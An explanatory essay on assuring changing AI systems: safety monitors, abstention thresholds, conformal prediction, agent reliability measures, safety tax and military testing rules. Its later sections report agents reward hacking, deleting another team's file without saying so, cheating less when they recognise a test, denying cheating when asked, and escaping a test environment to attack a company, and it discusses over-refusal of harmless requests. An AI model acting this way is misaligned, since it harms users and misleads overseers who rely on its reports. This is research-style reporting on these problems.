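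The monitor can also be too cautious because it tests the backup's path, not the path the controller intends to follow. Suppose the bus is approaching a level crossing. It can safely drive across and stop on the far side, but it can't safely stop on the rails. A monitor that only checks whether the bus could brake safely half a second from now would stop it before the crossing. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes this weakness and a method that reduces it by considering several moments for switching to the backup. Other filters change the proposed action as little as possible instead of replacing it, so the bus might slow down slightly where a simple switch would make it brake hard.

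Hobbs and colleagues write that the separation lets a designer "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". Developers can pursue performance freely in the learned controller, but part of the trade-off moves into the monitor, because the bus still loses time whenever the safe region is smaller than it needs to be. A monitor also protects only against the failures it checks for, so one that checks only for collisions would not stop the bus from driving to the wrong stop. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulations in which keeping a vehicle safe from moment to moment was not enough to keep its mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty.

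For a system that changes often, the main advantage is that engineers do not have to verify the monitor again when the learned controller changes. The safe region depends on the vehicle's physics and the backup, so the guarantee holds for any controller. This is stronger than an estimate of how many controller errors a monitor will catch, but it assumes that the monitor has accurate obstacle positions. If those positions come from the learned detector, retraining the detector also changes the monitor, and the earlier evidence no longer applies.

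### Training with the monitor switched on

A monitor can also run during training, so that a real robot does no damage while it learns, but the learned policy may come to depend on the monitor's corrections. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents with and without various parts of the monitoring setup. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. For docking, the craft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the craft approached.

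The researchers used two learning algorithms and four kinds of monitor, repeated each combination with ten random seeds, and tested the finished agents with the monitor on and off. These are the success rates for one algorithm with a monitor that simulated the backup's path:

| Task | Penalty in training when the monitor stepped in | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
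| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the monitor that corrects their actions. Dependence varied even between agents that differed only in their random seed. Penalizing each intervention made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. The worst design recorded the monitor's correction as if the agent had chosen it. On the pendulum, the easiest task, agents trained this way with the same algorithm lasted all 200 steps with the monitor on and an average of 65 with it off.

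Success rates can make an agent seem independent of its monitor even when the monitor intervenes often. With a precomputed safe region, two-dimensional docking agents trained without a penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the monitor on and 83% with it off. The monitor intervened about 242 times per attempt for these agents, but only about once for agents trained with a penalty. If a monitor missed the same share of unsafe actions from both groups, it would let through some 200 times as many from the agents trained without a penalty. A company would not notice this difference if it tested its controller only with the monitor on and counted only successes.

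The monitor was not essential to good training, since agents trained with only a penalty for breaking the limits were consistently among the best. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), by contrast, disabling both the monitor and its penalty made learned controllers need more frequent commands on all three simulated systems and hold two of them less steady. Because that experiment removed both at once, it can't separate their effects. Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty accounted for much of the benefit, and that the best reason to keep a monitor on during training is that the training takes place on real equipment.

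### When to answer and when to hand over

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a perception component abstain by reporting "unknown" when its uncertainty exceeds an acceptable level, so that the rest of the system does not treat a doubtful guess as a fact. The designer must choose the acceptable level of uncertainty.

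Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, gives the best choice when the costs of an error and a handover are known. Suppose an error costs 1 and a handover costs 0.1. If the system's answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. It should answer when

1 − p ≤ 0.1, which gives p ≥ 0.9

In general, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from a handover to the loss from an error. If a missed pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless handover, the detector should answer only when it is at least 99.9% confident.

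Raising the threshold moves a system along the curve that plots its error rate against the share of cases it answers. For example, a system might rank 1,000 scans by confidence and make 3 errors in the 600 most confident cases, 8 in the next 200, 15 in the next 100 and 40 in the last 100.

| Share answered | Errors among answered cases | Correct answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5% | 597 | 43 |
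| 80% | 1.4% | 789 | 31 |
| 90% | 2.9% | 874 | 36 |
| 100% | 6.6% | 934 | 66 |

The total cost is lowest when the system answers 80% of cases. Chow's rule sets the limit here at a 10% error rate, and the system is wrong on 4% of the last group it answers but would be wrong on 15% of the next. Abstaining makes the answers more reliable but reduces the number of cases the system gets right by itself.

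The curve slopes this way only if confidence helps distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, and the threshold is right only if predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The sepsis model whose predictions became too extreme after six months would have crossed any fixed threshold too often. The wording of a language model's answer is an especially poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those that didn't. Wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

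### Scores that reward guessing

Language models guess partly because developers choose and tune them by scores that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof of this incentive in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

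The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. A guess then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.9 means a deduction of 9 points. This is Chow's rule again, because an error then loses 10 points compared with a right answer and abstaining loses 1.

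OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the results of two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score with no deduction | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on ordinary accuracy but made almost three times as many errors as the more cautious model. Even the more cautious model was wrong on over half of the questions it answered, so if a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer earned, it would have scored higher by answering none.

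In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard on four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. On ordinary questions, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the models scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero at deductions of 3 and 9 points, so they were still overconfident even when told the penalties.

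Some tests, such as the one in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), now score a wrong guess below an abstention. Developers can also reward abstention in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A model can abstain more often without getting fewer answers right. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models each described 38.8% of their subjects correctly, but one was wrong on 30.0% and the other on 58.7%, because the first abstained far more. The second was therefore below the frontier. Three other models declined about half of the questions or more, which would make them tiresome to use as reference works. Whether half is too many depends on how serious an error is, so it can't be determined from a test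 that doesn't specify this.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the stated confidence with a guarantee based on past cases. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α and collects n labelled cases that the model did not see in training. For each one, the developer records how badly the right answer fitted, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The cut-off q is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

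k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new case, the system lists every answer whose score is no higher than q. With 999 past cases and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the right answer is on the list at least 95% of the time. The bus can act when the list contains only "pedestrian" or only "post", and hand over or slow down when it contains both.

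Conformal prediction works with any model, however bad its confidence estimates, though a poor model produces long lists of possible labels. But if the lists are guaranteed to contain the correct label 95% of the time, that figure is an average over all cases, and accuracy can be lower on the cases that the system answers alone. In a task with two labels, for example, lists that contain both can't be wrong. If half the lists contain both, the other half could be wrong 10% of the time and the average would still be 95%.

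The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that past and future cases were equally likely to have come in any order. Drift in the data breaks this assumption, as does fog if the past cases had none. Developers have to recompute the scores if they retrain the model. Very low error rates also require many labelled examples, because the cut-off exists only if n + 1 is at least 1/α. An error rate of one in ten million takes almost ten million examples.

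The cases the developer used determine what the guarantee covers. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes a robot failure detector that uses successful runs. Its guarantee limits false alarms on runs that would have succeeded. It does not ensure that the detector will notice a run that is about to fail, or that stepping in will be safe.

### When the backup has no safe move

Both methods depend on having something better available when the learned system stops. Wang and colleagues point out that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm. The monitor also needs trustworthy observations and must respond faster than the danger develops.

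At 36 km/h, the bus in the earlier example travels 5 metres during its half-second delay and another 12.5 while braking. If the detector first picks up a pedestrian at 12 metres, the bus is already outside its safe region, and braking can't prevent a collision even with a perfect monitor. The company can restore the guarantee by limiting the bus to about 29 km/h wherever its detection range is only 12 metres, which again reduces performance.

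Stopping is not always safe. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup controller might circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft's might move to an orbit that avoids other objects. These manoeuvres need room and fuel, so the monitor has to switch to the backup while enough of both remains. Some robots also learn their recovery behaviour, but *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that learned recovery can itself fail. The paper recommends checking the policy, monitor and backup together after any of them changes, looking for missed detections, delays and whether recovery is still possible.

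### People as the fallback

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each handover, as if the person always got the case right. If the person is wrong with probability e, the system should answer when 1 − p ≤ 0.1 + e. An error rate of 5% lowers the threshold for p from 0.9 to 0.85, and a rate of 20% lowers it to 0.7. The system should therefore answer more doubtful cases when the person is less reliable, though the two together are then less safe.

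A person may also respond too slowly. At 29 km/h, a bus travels 40 metres in 5 seconds. If the person needs that long to look up and understand the scene, handing over control will not protect a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. The bus has to stop by itself, and the person can then decide how it should continue.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. Suppose a hospital's system refers doubtful scans to a doctor along with its best guesses, which are right on 70% of them, while the doctor working alone would be right on 90%. If the doctor accepts half the guesses unchecked and judges the other scans alone, accuracy falls to 80%, which doubles the errors. The doctor will then have signed off on many of the machine's wrong guesses. Asking the doctor to decide before seeing the guess would keep the doctor's judgment more independent,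 but it would take some extra time.

Abstention can also mislead people. When a system abstains on hard cases, its supervisors may learn to stop checking the cases it does answer, where its confident errors occur.

Handovers also tend to happen at the same time, because the conditions that make one bus need help affect nearby buses too. Suppose ten remote operators supervise 1,000 buses, and on a clear day 2 buses need help at any moment. On a foggy morning, 200 might need it at once. If each case takes three minutes, the last bus waits an hour. The company can hire enough operators for its worst morning, leave full buses waiting at the kerb, or lower the threshold so that the detectors handle more cases without an operator, in the weather where they are least reliable.

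## Consistency and safety training in language models and agents

Handing cases to a person is expensive, so companies would like systems that rarely need help. Suppose the bus company uses an AI agent that reads each refund request, looks up the ticket and issues a refund if the rules allow one. Its developer reports that it succeeds in 90% of attempts. Whether the company can let it handle refunds unsupervised depends on how the failures are spread, and on whether the training that keeps the agent from doing harm also makes it worse at its work.

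### Eight successes in a row

If every attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes running is 0.9^8, or 43%. Researchers call the chance of k successes in k attempts "pass^k", and the chance of at least one success "pass@k":

pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This agent is practically certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts. That figure is useful to a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the version that works, but not to a passenger who makes one request.

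As with the detector that failed only in fog, the average doesn't show whether the agent fails at random or always on the same tasks.

| | Succeeds on every task with probability 0.9 | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks done right eight times running | 43% | 90% |
| Tasks done right at least once in eight attempts | almost 100% | 90% |

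The second agent suits the bus company better because staff can learn which requests it gets wrong, perhaps those involving two tickets, and handle those themselves. The first agent will eventually make mistakes on every kind of request.

Real models fall between the two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, gives the example of GPT-5 on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on fewer than one task in 200. Because its failures are concentrated in certain tasks, the actual share is roughly a third.

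### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found that reliability rose slowly across two years of models, but this result depends partly on how they measured reliability. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline.

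The researchers ran each task five times with the same instructions. They also tried five rewordings of the instructions, changed data formats, and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What it measures | Results for recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take the same actions and use the same resources | Outcomes still vary; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
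| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded requests | Most models cope well with the first two; rewording affects some much more than others |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures | A closer match; better separation on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm that does | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

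The two parts of predictability are easy to confuse. If an agent reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them, its confidence matches its success rate perfectly but doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. The bus company needs that information to decide which refunds a person should check.

For consistency of outcome, the researchers take the share p of successful runs on each task and average

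(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. An agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, and one with a 90% chance scores 0.64. (With only five runs per task, luck raises these scores slightly: the agent with an even chance would get about 0.2 on average.) An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

The robustness measures have the same property, since they divide accuracy under disturbance by ordinary accuracy. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, while one that falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95, though the first still succeeds more than twice as often. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. But it means that agents can become much more likely to do a job properly while their reliability score rises slowly. For example, suppose an agent used to fail every time on half of its tasks, now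 fails every time on only a tenth, and has always succeeded on the rest. Its consistency has not changed, but the share of tasks it gets right eight times in a row has risen from 50% to 90%.

Whether more capable models are more reliable depends on what a buyer means by reliability. Rising accuracy generally raises the probability that a model does what the job requires, but two years of progress have done little to make agents do the same job the same way each time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and does not always use the same one.

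These results come from two fixed benchmarks with one agent framework each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Benchmark errors can also make an agent look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and dropping the faulty tasks noticeably improved the predictability scores.

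### Task length at different success rates

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on each task, runs the model on it six times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

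Requiring a higher success rate greatly shortens the horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's estimates for the first two models below. The third row gives the estimate for a later model as of February 2026.

| Model | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
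| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 |

In these figures, the length of task that models can do 50% of the time grew much faster than the length they can do 80% of the time. The difference may be partly an artefact, because METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected an error in its calculations in March. METR describes the two trends as very similar.

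Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, according to METR's November update, the best models could finish tasks that take a person several working days, and that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon is 5.5 to 14 times shorter and doubles at the same pace, a user who needs 80% success has to wait roughly 9 to 14 months longer for a task of any given length.

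Safety-critical work needs success rates far above 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending the fitted curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and about 9 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 is the much stronger model, so it is unlikely to be worse at simple tasks. More likely, a curve fitted mainly to long and difficult tasks is a poor guide to rare failures on easy ones.

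METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most work, with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. The November update added some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

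### What safety training costs

The same parameters produce a model's refusals and its reasoning, so training that changes one can change the other. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) turns this into a definition. Let J(θ) be a model's performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ its parameters before safety training and θ its parameters afterwards. Then

safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ) if this is positive, and zero otherwise

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This definition assumes that every method causes a loss, but that should be tested for each method by comparing the same model before and after the training.

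The older term is "alignment tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021. In 2022, InstructGPT's developers reported the best-known early case, a loss on standard tests after training on human feedback. People compared answers, and training made the preferred kind more likely. The survey describes a later, broader study that found losses from such training in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering.

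Of the remedies in that study, model merging worked best. Developers keep a copy of the model from before the training and average its parameters with those of the trained model:

θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Setting α to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one. Values in between can keep much of the new behaviour while losing less of the old ability, though a small loss remained.

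The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason improved its reasoning but made it less safe. Later safety training restored its safety but weakened its reasoning somewhat. Of the two sets of safety examples tested, the one that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more.

These two results are consistent with a trade-off frontier but can't establish one, because a third set of examples might beat both. The order of events also suggests catastrophic forgetting, since each stage damaged what the previous stage had taught, including the first, where nobody was trying to trade away safety. Forgetting would produce the same pattern even if safety and reasoning were perfectly compatible. If it is the main cause, methods that limit forgetting should reduce the tax.

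*Mitigating Safety Tax* lists one method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and others that change the training examples, for instance by filtering safety-related reasoning taken from an existing reasoning model. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and reasoning.

SAVeR² first trains the model on examples that reason about safety, then selects questions of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for answers that pass checks run by a program. Moderate difficulty matters because this kind of training usually compares several answers to the same question, and the model can't learn from the comparison if all of them pass or all of them fail. The stated aim is to improve safety without reducing general ability.

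According to the survey, earlier remedies reduced the performance loss but did not quite eliminate it. Training of this kind has also sometimes raised test scores. None of this evidence suggests that safety reduces performance by a fixed amount, and the large losses seem to come from crude methods. Later updates can also undo the safety training, so a developer may have to repeat it and accept another loss in performance.

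### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all of its reasoning ability and still become less useful if it over-refuses, meaning that it declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it might refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous. Mathematics and programming tests contain few such requests, so they don't measure most of this loss of usefulness.

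Because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, even a low rate of over-refusal can produce more wrong refusals than correct ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 99% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It correctly refuses 99 requests and wrongly refuses 1,998, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes.

The developer could make the model more willing to answer. If it then refused 94% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, it would answer five more harmful requests and about 1,500 more harmless ones. This is an improvement only if one harmful answer does less damage than 300 needless refusals. Help with a biological weapon obviously does more damage than that, while a recipe for a mild prank does less, so a sensible developer would set different refusal thresholds for different subjects.

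Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A model that more accurately distinguishes the nurse's question from a poisoner's can reduce both. *Mitigating Safety Tax* describes one approach, training on deliberately difficult examples, and reports that it improved refusal of harmful questions and reduced refusal of harmless ones.

### Cheating on tasks

For agents, safety and usefulness often coincide. Reward hacking, or cheating, means satisfying the check on a task while violating its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example from tests by the security company Gray Swan. An agent was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this, so it both did harm and did the job badly.

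Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
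| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two models that lead the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were both among the seven that cheated least. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that the most capable model from each company complied best with rules.

This doesn't show that capability makes agents honest. The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. How a company trains its models may matter more than how capable they are. The ranking also doesn't show whether honesty reduces task performance, because it doesn't include the same models without the training that discouraged cheating.

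Preventing cheating can make models look less capable than before, even when they are not. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of a set of security tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. If a developer stopped all the cheating and changed nothing else, the pass rate would fall by 15.4 points. That drop could be mistaken for a loss of capability from making the models safer, though they would be solving as many tasks as before.

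Telling the models not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to as little as 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when given some of these instructions, and some of the cheating shifted from looking up solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

### What the rankings leave out

With only twenty-five scenarios, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models could easily change. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

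These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and other tests give different rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, though the two had tied on Gray Swan's test. A bus company can't use either benchmark to determine how often its own refund agent would cheat. If the 0.8% rate did carry over, and the agent's tasks were independent, the agent would still have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

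Models may also behave differently when it is obvious that they are being tested. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is weak evidence of good behaviour in real use, and it becomes weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

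Scores also depend on whether cheating is detected. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and language models can both be unreliable judges, and so builds tasks with planted loopholes that a program can monitor. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs on tasks from a benchmark where an earlier audit had found it in 0.3% of logs. The two percentages have different denominators, but that can't explain such a large gap. Asking models whether they cheated can't replace checking. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

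Testing agents individually misses the risk that cheating will spread when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because these failures are not independent, multiplying single-agent success rates can give a badly wrong estimate of the chance that no agent in a team cheats during a day.

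A model that does well against one hazard may do badly against another. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A low failure rate per attempt also gives little protection against a persistent attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse failed in 1.4% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts.

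Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so developers can't train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Agents at work

Apart from the arithmetic, nearly all of these results come from fixed benchmarks, and there is much less evidence from real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This test is stricter than most benchmarks because the people who needed the work judged it, but it covers only one organisation.

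Incident reports document failures outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports from users. A language model classified 17.2% of these as destructive actions and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

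Nobody has verified these reports, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody knows how many tasks the agents carried out. The 3,607 incidents would be a rate of about one in 280 if there were a million tasks, but about one in 280,000 if there were a billion. Users also tend to report dramatic failures and may never notice subtle ones, such as a refund that is slightly too large.

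Tests can also cause field incidents. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's scorer.

How much this matters depends on who checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to someone who reviews its output, but is unacceptable when it acts alone. If the bus company wants its agent to issue refunds alone, it has to test the agent on the company's own refund requests. By the rule of three, showing that the agent cheats on fewer than one request in 1,000 takes about 3,000 requests with no cheating. Someone who can recognise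 cheating has to check all of them, and the test has to be repeated for each new version of the model.

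## How armed forces test and field changing systems

An armed force has to retest each new version of a system, and it also has an enemy who is trying to make the old tests irrelevant. The European Defence Agency gives the example of an enemy who covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. A fighter aircraft's detector has learned to treat vegetation as background, so by morning it may no longer find the batteries. The armed force can retrain the detector before the next mission or send crews out with one it knows is out of date.

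### Enemies, secret data and the cost of waiting

A civil operating domain changes slowly, and often only after an authority has approved the change. In the agency's account, the domain of a military system shifts with the enemy's tactics. Unlike fog on a bus route, an enemy adapts to a detector that works well. An enemy who loses missile batteries to a retrained detector will try another disguise, or put out decoys to mislead the next round of training. A failure rate measured in past trials therefore holds only while the enemy behaves as before.

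Some military systems largely avoid this problem. Software that predicts wear in aircraft engines has to cope with dust and heat, but rarely with deception. In 2025 the agency also considered deception a remote concern for basic tasks, such as driving across country without satellite navigation, because machines did them too poorly for anyone to bother interfering.

Many military tasks have little data, and secrecy limits who may use it. Suppose reconnaissance aircraft bring back 150 images of the newly camouflaged batteries. Engineers train the detector on 100 and test it on the other 50. If it finds all 50, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of batteries hidden this way. The old version might miss most of them, so one night's work could show that the new version is much better at finding them.

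It is harder to show overnight that the new version has not begun to mistake lorries parked under trees for missile batteries. Recorded images from earlier missions can help, though they may include too few lorries under trees. The agency recommends filling such gaps with synthetic images, but only with some measure of how closely they match real conditions.

Realistic trials are rare too. An exercise can imitate an enemy's known tactics, but the enemy may save others for a war. Live missiles are also too expensive to fire by the thousand.

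Waiting for better evidence can also kill people. Unlike a bus company, which can keep its buses in the garage until testing is finished, a city under missile attack needs its defences immediately. If a new version would stop 90 of every 100 missiles instead of 80, and the enemy fires 100 a month, each month of testing lets through ten missiles that the new version would have stopped. But a faulty air defence system endangers its own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

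### What the rules require after a change

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and on weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The 2023 edition requires realistic testing before use. After the initial operational tests, any further change must go through verification and testing again to confirm that it has not degraded "critical safety features". The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of what might cause such a change.

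The directive calls for regression tests of the software, automated where feasible, and for extra tests of any new operating state. This suits conventional software, where a new state might be a mode that fires without a second confirmation. But a retrained network can recognise different objects as targets while keeping the same states, such as searching, tracking and attacking.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the original's. The 2023 directive does not forbid learning in service, but a weapon that changed its own parameters every day would need new tests every day, which makes such learning impractical.

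How much evidence those tests must produce depends on which service runs them. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a US Navy officer's study of how the services buy AI, notes that a Pentagon manual requires test data independent of the contractor's training data. But each service sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial tests. If the Navy wants to adapt software that the Air Force has certified for monitoring aircraft engines to ships' turbines, the Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's evidence.

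Britain's rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its reliability principle requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The ministry's 2022 policy, which JSP 936 puts into practice, requires regular review and testing of performance limits, particularly as systems "learn and evolve over time" or enter new settings. The rules therefore expect some systems to learn in service and require continuing assurance. They do not set a failure rate or a number of trials, so how demanding they are depends on the people who apply them. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI.

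The European Defence Agency's white paper goes furthest in accepting rapid change, but it is non-binding advice to governments and industry, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. The paper describes a need for "a model updated overnight to prepare for the next mission the next day". Repeating the full approval process could take too long for that, so the agency proposes incremental qualification, in which each update passes through defined stages of testing before gradual use in live missions. It also suggests continuous learning as one way to make better use of scarce data.

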